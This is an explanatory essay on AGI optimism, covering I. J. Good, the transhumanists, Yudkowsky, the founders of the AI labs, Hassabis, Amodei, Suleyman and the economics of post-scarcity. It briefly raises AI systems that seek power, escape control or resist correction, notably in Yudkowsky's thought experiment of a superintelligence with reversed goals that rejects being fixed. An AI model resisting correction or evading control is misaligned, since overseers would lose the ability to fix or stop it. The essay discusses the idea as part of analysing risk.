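# AGI optimism: the hope that aligned artificial general intelligence would bring abundance and a galaxy-wide civilisation, and why many who hold it worry about alignment

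## What is AGI optimism, and where did it come from?

AGI optimism is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make the world immensely better if it reliably did what is good for people. Optimists expect such AGI to end most disease and poverty, and eventually to let civilisation spread across the galaxy. Many of them work at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and some think the change is close. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's leaders signalled in August 2026 that AGI was within reach. AGI optimism is also common among people who warn that AGI could kill everyone.

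### The terms

AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. People in the field define the threshold differently. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that his test is whether the AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. The system would have to propose conjectures worth proving, not just prove hard ones. Perrigo contrasted this with a looser standard, which he attributed to technologists, of a system that does economically valuable labour better or more cheaply than a person. Two people who predict AGI "within five years" may therefore be predicting different things.

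Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity want, including when nobody is checking, and misalignment means failing to do so. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes between containing a system, which means securing and controlling it whatever its aims, and aligning it, which means making it care enough about humans not to harm them.

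Post-scarcity is a state in which the goods people need are so cheap to produce that lack of them no longer limits anyone's life. Some things, such as beachfront land and first place in a race, would still be scarce.

### Value, odds and speed

"Optimism" about AGI can mean that success would be enormously good, that success is likely, or that sooner is better. None of these claims implies another. A patient can believe that an operation would restore her sight, that it will probably fail, and that the surgeon should wait a year for better instruments.

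Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about AI, accepts the claim about value and rejects the other two. On his website, he introduces his essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* by asking why the rule that life is good and death is bad should flip at some critical age. He wants people to have long lives, but he thinks misalignment is close to certain with anything like present methods, so he wants nobody to build AGI now.

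Accelerationists accept all three claims. The best-known group call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, and their figurehead holds that "you cannot stop the acceleration". Rudolf and Florence, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum who want more hopeful thinking about AI, agree with the e/acc emphasis on growth and energy. But they object that accelerationists treat the usefulness of innovation as a law of nature and show little curiosity about exceptions. This is a disagreement about how likely the next technology is to be useful. The good record of past technologies is some evidence that it will be, but weak evidence if it can act on its own.

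Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a third combination of views. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the good outcome in detail. In a Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he said that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, and immediately afterwards spoke of "immense and grave risks". In 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued for pacing, which means slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

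Much confusion in public argument comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, a list of diseases that AI might cure is evidence of how valuable AI could be, but not of whether developers will manage to align it.

### I. J. Good and the last invention

The hope and the alarm are equally old. Both appear in a lecture given at IBM by Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1959) argued that once engineers had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the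 important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012) lists the lecture in a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, as a call for human-friendly goals.

Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

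His better-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

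Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to keep it that way. Writers often omit this condition, although the argument itself is "rarely left out of discussions of artificial intelligence", as James Barrat wrote on Gizmodo. Rudolf and Florence, for example, report Good as saying simply that AI is the last invention humanity ever needs to make.

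The same paper contains an early attempt to put a monetary value on the utopia. Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". At that value, even a minute chance of success would justify spending a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the value may be negative, a small chance of building the machine is also a small chance of a loss on the same scale, so the size of the stakes no longer settles whether to spend the money.

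Good nevertheless favoured building the machine. He wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to Barrat, Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

### The transhumanists

Good had found it curious that so few people outside science fiction discussed the intelligence explosion. Transhumanists took up the idea. They want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. A group of them in California started the magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s, and in the 1990s they argued on an internet mailing list called Extropians.

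Much of the argument concerned the singularity, an idea of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The singularity is a point beyond which the future becomes impossible to extrapolate because minds greater than human ones are shaping it. In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He asked whether anyone could guide events "so that we may survive". He also disagreed with Good, arguing that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool.

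Both men set their dates too early. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. Their record is a reason to discount confident dates from their successors, but it is little evidence about whether such a machine will ever be built.

The Extropians also worried about disruption. In a debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney imagined ideas leaving laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push forward as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. Finney called this "social shear" and added that shear strain often resolves catastrophically.

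### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky came out of this circle. In his 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled growing up with dreams of the galaxy and "effective immortality", then taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library. One sentence in the book, about human history reaching a singularity, immediately convinced him of what he would do with the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he had a web page, which he announced to the Extropians list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

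*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000.

Yudkowsky's hurry rested on an argument about ethics. He reasoned that if there is a right thing to do, a superintelligence would be clever enough to discover it and would then do it, so ethical worries were no reason to delay. On this view, intelligence alone makes a good outcome likely, and it follows almost directly that superintelligence should be built quickly.

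Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated benevolence as something that designers would have to work out and build in. By his own later account, the decisive break came around 2002, when he began to think of intelligence as an optimisation process, something that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. On this view, greater intelligence makes the steering more accurate but does not determine which outcomes it aims for. Suppose one superintelligence does what is right, and a second is identical except that a step at the very start of its decision procedure reverses every goal. The second is equally intelligent but does the opposite. If both machines are possible, intelligence alone does not guarantee good conduct.

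Even if the reversed machine noticed the reversal, it would judge any correction by its reversed goals, and by those goals the correction would be a mistake. This answers defenders of the old view who argue that a truly intelligent mind would correct itself. But the thought experiment shows only that a superintelligence with terrible aims is possible. People still dispute how likely real developers are to produce one.

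Yudkowsky continued to believe that aligned AGI would be just as valuable, but he changed his mind about how likely it was to go well, and so about how quickly to build it. Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to SL4, the mailing list where he and others discussed these ideas. They point out that the list's members were at first aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe.

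### The laboratories

The people who went on to build AGI were reading the same websites. In September 2008, commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, then a young AI researcher, questioned the plan of solving the safety problem before building a powerful AGI. He thought anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design to study would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that put safety first would probably be overtaken and would be unlikely to affect the future. Vladimir Nesov answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", while AGI researchers kept telling him, "If you delay, someone else will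 take the prize!"

Nobody in this exchange doubted that aligned AGI would be worth having. Legg was right that a group could lose all influence by being slow but, as Nesov pointed out, speed doesn't help a group whose own machine would be a disaster. The disagreement is about whether being first gives a careful developer any real power to make the outcome safer.

Two years later Legg founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis recalled to Fortune's editor in chief that its mission was "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). This turned Good's idea of a last invention into a business plan, since a company that built such an intelligence could use it to work on both cancer and fusion instead of choosing between them.

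Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Fortune reports that the purchase scared Elon Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival with Sam Altman, and they and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop trying to build AGI, but Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in it, as Rudolf and Florence note.

As the technology improved, people in AI safety talked less about the good outcome. Rudolf and Florence give several reasons for this. Those who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, and those who worked on policy avoided mentioning a galaxy-wide civilisation to seem less weird. Technical researchers now had real machine-learning systems to study, and focused on those. Accelerationists and company heads took up the grand version of the hope.

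### The belief in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis gives the fullest recent statement of AGI optimism. When Perrigo asked him in April 2025 for the best case, he said that AGI would be the most beneficial technology ever invented "if it's done properly and responsibly". Ten or more years on, he said, it might have helped cure all diseases and supplied new sources of energy. He described the optimistic view as a world of "maximum human flourishing, traveling the stars".

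In Hassabis's account of "radical abundance", AI helps to develop fusion, better batteries and superconductors, and energy then costs almost nothing. Water shortages end, because desalination needs only energy and seawater. Rocket fuel becomes cheap too, because the same energy can split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. Cheap fuel makes space travel affordable, and asteroids supply minerals. Resources would then no longer be a fixed stock in which one party's gain is another's loss, and Hassabis thinks this would remove a major source of both conflict and inequality.

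Perrigo objected that this doesn't settle how wealth is distributed, since somebody will own the asteroid mines and land stays finite. Hassabis granted much of this, saying that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that, perhaps with a new political philosophy. He added that he had not spent much time on the question. His claim about abundance is about production costs, and it would take a further argument to show that cheap goods lead to a good society for everyone.

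Demis Hassabis's dates for this future have varied more than the conditions he attaches to it. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he expects people to "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", which he thinks will begin in 2030. A few weeks earlier, he had told Perrigo that the infrastructure for mining asteroids alone would take decades, and in February 2026 he told Fortune that the new golden era was ten to fifteen years away. Like his other predictions, the one about the galaxy is conditional, in this case on "if everything goes well".

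In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and estimates that its impact will be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He writes that resources might stop limiting human progress. He makes all this conditional on AGI being "built and deployed responsibly". He is confident that people can manage the technical risks, but only if they give themselves the time and space, and he says the field and wider society are not doing so because companies and countries have locked themselves into a race. He proposes an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Semafor reported this as a call for a possible mandated pause, which is stronger than his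 wording.

Hassabis makes the claim about value here, but not the claim about speed. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems that seek power and escape control were the default path or a remote possibility, Hassabis declined to give odds. He said that leading experts disagree and that nobody yet knows enough to quantify the risk.

A month after the essay, Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages to staff from him and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, that seem slightly at odds. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right. Pichai wrote of the company's AI work as a whole that "we have to accelerate".

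Suleyman, who announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, includes safety in his description of utopia. He calls the prize enormous and expects cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040. He then asks how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system built to keep getting smarter than its makers. He says that developers would have to do this "constantly, in perpetuity", that every laboratory and government would have to take part, and that he has met no one with a reassuring answer.

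He proposes instead to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that stays subordinate to people, works mostly within particular domains and has limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 85% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while human doctors, by his account, score about 20% at most. He expects such systems to deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks.

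Suleyman's case is least secure here, because a system that excels only at diagnosis is not a superintelligence in the usual sense. Narrow systems are easier to contain because they do less, but the benefits that Good and later DeepMind promised depended on a general system that could do everything. It is not yet known whether a collection of specialist systems could produce fusion power and new medicines at the same rate, and Suleyman offers the medical result more as a direction than as proof. He also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than his, so his plan depends on companies and governments agreeing to hold them back.

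## How would aligned AGI end scarcity?

Most goods are scarce because people have to make them, and there are only so many people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that around two-thirds of GDP pays for labour. Much of the rest pays for machines and buildings that other workers made earlier. AGI would change this by turning labour into something a factory can produce. Optimists expect the change to come in steps, each making the next cheaper.

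### From copied workers to robots that build robots

The process would start in data centres. Raising and educating a human engineer takes more than twenty years, but once a company has trained an AI engineer, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, order materials and direct experiments. Millions of copies could run at once, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. At ten times human speed, a million copies would do as much thinking as ten million people.

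Amodei wrote in 2024 that such AI could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away, and warned that the same country of geniuses might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

Copying the software costs almost nothing, but the copies need hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. It projects that American data centres will absorb $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of GDP than the railways took in their day. Those data centres would need at least as much electricity as all American homes use. Digital labour is therefore expensive at first, and it depends on the existing economy for human electricians and scarce chips.

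Digital workers could then speed up research, designing better drugs, batteries, chips and robots. Any number of people can use a design at once without using it up, so a thousand extra inventors might improve every kitchen in the world, while a thousand extra cooks could staff only a few hundred.

Better designs would then make energy and robots cheap. Hassabis describes a chain from fusion to desalinated water to rocket fuel. Robots would be needed for physical work, such as laying bricks, that software can't do alone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would happen if AI did the cognitive work and AI with robots did the physical work, all more cheaply than people.

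Finally, robots would build robots. If a set of robots, mines, power plants and factories could build a complete copy of itself in a year, and each copy did the same, there would be 1,024 sets after ten years. Nobody knows what the real doubling time would be, but a short enough one would make labour plentiful within a human lifetime.

Material abundance requires all the steps. If the process stopped after the data centres, people would have nearly free software, legal drafting and engineering design, but would still wait months for a plumber.

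### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei doesn't expect all this overnight. He wants people to ask how much faster a task goes when whoever does it is smarter, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more geniuses. He lists five things that hold intelligence back:

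- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even a far cleverer forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the need for their consent.
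- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Alignment makes the fourth limit stricter, so the abundance it makes possible would arrive more slowly. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. It wouldn't, for example, test a drug on patients who hadn't agreed to take it.

He thinks intelligence can loosen many of these limits over time. For instance, a better cell model might replace an animal experiment, and a better-designed trial might need fewer patients. In his best-known estimate, he applies this reasoning to biology and guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

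Amodei counts about one major discovery a year in biology, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He believes a larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. The same people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them in parallel.

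Each of these observations could have another explanation. Scientists who make one big discovery get money and good students, which help them make the next, and CRISPR may have had to wait for cheap genome sequencing as well as a clever idea. Amodei calls his figure a guess. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments can't start until others finish, however many researchers there are.

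Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle, but Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Detecting a gain of a few months of life takes a huge study. When a treatment works very well, the effect shows up quickly. The COVID vaccines, for example, received approval in nine months. He therefore allows about a year per drug and expects developers to test many drugs at once.

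On this basis he foresees treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan forecast is the most doubtful. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he concedes that much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. Ageing also takes decades, so researchers would need reliable early markers of it to learn quickly whether a treatment works.

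Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economies depend on institutions and corruption can defeat a good plan. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. He starts from about $2,000 per person, which at 20% a year would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so reaching it would take the whole decade, and population growth would make it take longer.

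### How growth could feed on itself

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, engines and computers all arrived in that time, but none changed the long-run rate, according to an article by Jones recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The rate held even though the computing power on the average desk grew about 100-million-fold.

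The usual explanation is that a shortage of people limits growth. A farmer with two tractors doesn't plough twice as much land, so adding machines brings diminishing returns. Lasting growth in income per person has to come from new ideas, but these seem to be getting harder to find, and the number of researchers looking for them can't rise quickly. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

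Now suppose that machines can do every job. Each new machine brings its own operator, and the diminishing returns disappear. Write K for the stock of machines and B for what a unit of machines produces in a year, so that output is B × K. If people reinvest a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows at a yearly rate of

0.2 × B − 0.05

If B is 0.4, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, growth is 3% a year, an ordinary rate. If better designs double B, growth rises to 11%, and if they double it again, to 27%. Full automation with no further invention gives steady growth, but growth accelerates when some of the output pays for research that raises B.

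Jones and Tonetti use a simple equation to show how strong this feedback has to be:

growth rate = g × X^(Φ − 1)

Here X is the size of the economy relative to its starting size, g is the starting growth rate and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate stays constant when Φ = 1 and rises as the economy gets bigger when Φ is above 1. With Φ = 2 and a starting rate of 4%, the economy first doubles in twelve and a half years, then in a little over six, then in about three. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into 25 years. Energy and matter would run out before output became infinite, but an economy could go through several of these doublings before reaching those limits.

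Φ is lower when ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending has to grow by 3% for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%. Automation raises Φ because machines improve much faster than people do. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to historical data on American private business, Φ is 0.95, just short of an explosion. When they assume that every machine improves as quickly as those in the computer industry have, Φ is 2.06.

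### The last tenth of the work

The obstacle to this acceleration is that tasks depend on one another. Economists call a task a weak link if its failure can ruin the whole project, however well the other tasks are done. In 1986, for example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, called O-rings.

How much richer would an economy get if AI could do, almost for free, the tasks that take up $90 of every $100 of spending? The other $10 goes on slow work that still needs people. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

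That depends on how well a flood of cheap things can make up for a shortage of the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 it can't make up for it at all, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At σ = 1 no task is essential, and making a single one of them free would send output to infinity. Between the two, Jones and Tonetti show that output multiplies by

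(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free. With s at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Output if the amount of slow work stays the same | Output if everyone and everything freed moves to the slow work |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | × 1 | × 10 |
| 0.3 | × 2.7 | × 27 |
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 0.75 | × 1,000 | × 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti favour an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3. At that value, free labour in nine-tenths of the economy would make the whole economy 2.7 times as large, the same increase as fifty years of ordinary 2% growth.

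Their formula holds the amount of slow work fixed, which understates the possible gain. People who no longer write software or drive lorries could retrain as electricians and carers. If all the freed workers and machines switched to slow work and did it equally well, there would be ten times as much of it and output would rise about 27-fold. Few programmers would immediately make good kindergarten teachers, so the actual increase would fall somewhere between the two columns.

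In either column, the gain comes only once. Afterwards, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. Automating the remaining tasks would remove this limit, and the last ones bring the largest gains. At σ = 0.3, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the multiple in the middle column from 2.7 to 7.2.

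The same formula gives modest gains for more familiar cases. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so making all of it free would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive labour to be a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Radiology is a small real-world example. Jones observes that because radiologists do more than read scans, there are more of them now, on higher pay, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training them.

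Jones and Tonetti used their model to project economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If all machines improve as computers have, growth nears 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical half of this work relies on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points if the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's answers.

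A bigger problem with using the slow forecast against AGI is that it assumes automation will keep its old pace, which rules AGI out. AGI could by definition do nearly all intellectual work, and with good robots it could do most physical work too. Someone who expects it in the 2030s can accept every equation in the model and reject only the assumption about pace. Bayesian Investor makes this kind of reply in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which finds much of what Jones says sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links.

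Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

Jones thinks growth could explode, "but slowly". He also thinks weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward, because building something takes every link in the chain, while wrecking it takes only one. A system that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal break into the financial system long before it could double anyone's income.

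### The evidence from 2026

The clearest support for the optimists comes from mathematics. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers construct counterexamples, which are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and prove the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two years earlier, Amodei had included proving unsolved theorems in his definition of powerful AI.

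Mathematics is also the field where his five limits matter least. A proof needs no cell cultures, patients or permission, and a computer can check it. These results are strong evidence that intelligence achieves a great deal where nothing else is in short supply, but they don't show how much it would achieve in a hospital.

In laboratory science, the bottleneck is already moving. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the delay moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The weak-link economists would predict this. Having more good hypotheses than they can test is also a gain for scientists,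 because they can pick the best.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator estimates that approval will take three to four years if things go well.

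Rentosertib doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because his estimate of about a year per drug was for treatments with much larger effects than today's. But if final trials keep taking three or four years, a decade has room for only two or three attempts, one after another, at any one disease. Companies could still test hundreds of drugs at the same time. The first cures would arrive late in the decade, and then many might arrive together if enough patients volunteered for trials.

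AI's effects on the economy as a whole have so far come mostly from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with and without the boom. The estimated gain in GDP from the buildout is only about 0.3%, because Furman assumes that about three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the buildout brings the total to about 0.6%.

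These are effects of spending, and a boom in building shopping centres could produce similar ones. The case for abundance depends on productivity, meaning how much people can make with a given amount of work. Furman leaves productivity out of the estimate and calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged AI's effect on productivity small so far, and attributed the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

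The AI boom is making some things scarcer. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for memory chips, and Furman finds that spending on other non-residential construction, excluding power, fell by 13% in a year. These effects are a poor guide to what AGI would do, because AGI doesn't exist yet and investment always uses resources before it produces any. But software can already prove famous theorems and hasn't made the country visibly richer, and anyone who expected it to have done so by now has to explain why.

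### Do organisations set the pace?

One explanation is that AI has sped up invention more than changes in how people work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than its capability will. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

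Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. Technological determinists think superintelligence will remove any obstacle between an invention and its use. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI company heads in this camp, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the belief and so focus on slowing the technology. Defenders of the status quo treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues blame this attitude for resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

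Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything, and a sceptic replies that the bottleneck is trials, which take years, rather than discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They have founded a non-profit laboratory, STABL, to work on such questions.

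Kapoor and colleagues link to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an instance of determinism, which is a little unfair to Amodei. He rejects the idea of an instant transformation, lists "constraints from humans" among his five limits and discusses how to shorten trials. The main disagreement is over who removes the obstacles. Amodei expects intelligence increasingly to get around them, while Kapoor and colleagues expect people to have to reform institutions one at a time. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a country with aligned AGI and a working cure could still wait years for the cure to reach patients.

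They also doubt that AI is as close to doing general research as the mathematical results suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where a computer can verify success and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. That fits the record of 2026, when the spectacular successes came in proofs. But they tested particular systems at a particular time, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

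How much organisations can delay abundance depends partly on whether competitors can bypass them. A software firm that declines to use AI can lose its customers to a new company with five employees and ten thousand digital workers, but a hospital that declines keeps its patients if the law bars cheaper rivals. Abundance would therefore probably come early in goods that anyone may sell and late in medicine, law, housing and energy, which meet a large part of people's needs but require permission to provide.

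### What would stay scarce

Even if all the obstacles were overcome and robots could make anything that anyone can design, some things would stay scarce because more production can't increase their supply.

Land is the clearest example of a limit on abundance. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Technology can make better use of what exists, through taller buildings, desert farms and faster trains, and a spacefaring civilisation could reach the minerals of other planets, but none of that would put more homes within a short walk of one's parents. Perrigo asked Hassabis the separate question of who would own the land and the machines.

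Status is scarce because it depends on rank, and half of any population will always rank in the lower half. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things that people value for their rank, and the supply of these goods doesn't grow when everyone gets richer. If every family could afford the fees at the most admired school in the country, the school would still have the same number of places and would have to choose pupils some other way.

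Other people's attention is limited too. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, and giving someone an hour of undivided attention takes one of them, so on average people can receive only as much as they give. AI could offer unlimited patient company, which may do just as well for some purposes. But Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as music and sport, and even a perfect recording is no substitute for a listener who wants a human singer in the room.

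The worked example suggests that the price of such things could rise. Once nine-tenths of what people buy costs almost nothing, nearly all their spending goes on the remaining tenth. If incomes rise tenfold and the number of homes in central London stays the same, rents there can rise tenfold too. Post-scarcity would still be possible, because nobody needs a place at the most admired school. Housing is a harder case because everyone needs a home, and although robots could build a good house for anyone almost for free, people would still compete for locations.

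## What would people live for if machines did all the work?

Abundance would leave people with a lot of free time, and critics of utopian thinking doubt that anyone would enjoy it for long. George Orwell remarked that the Christian heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, opponents of life extension routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive objection. If the critics are right, even an aligned AGI that did everything optimists hope for would be worth much less than they think.

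The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that AI could wipe out humanity, has written one of the longest replies to this question. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a "solved world" in which people have developed superintelligence safely and put it to good use, and asks what they would do then. He doesn't predict such a world. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia" and that people should spend most of their time on making sure humanity gets there.

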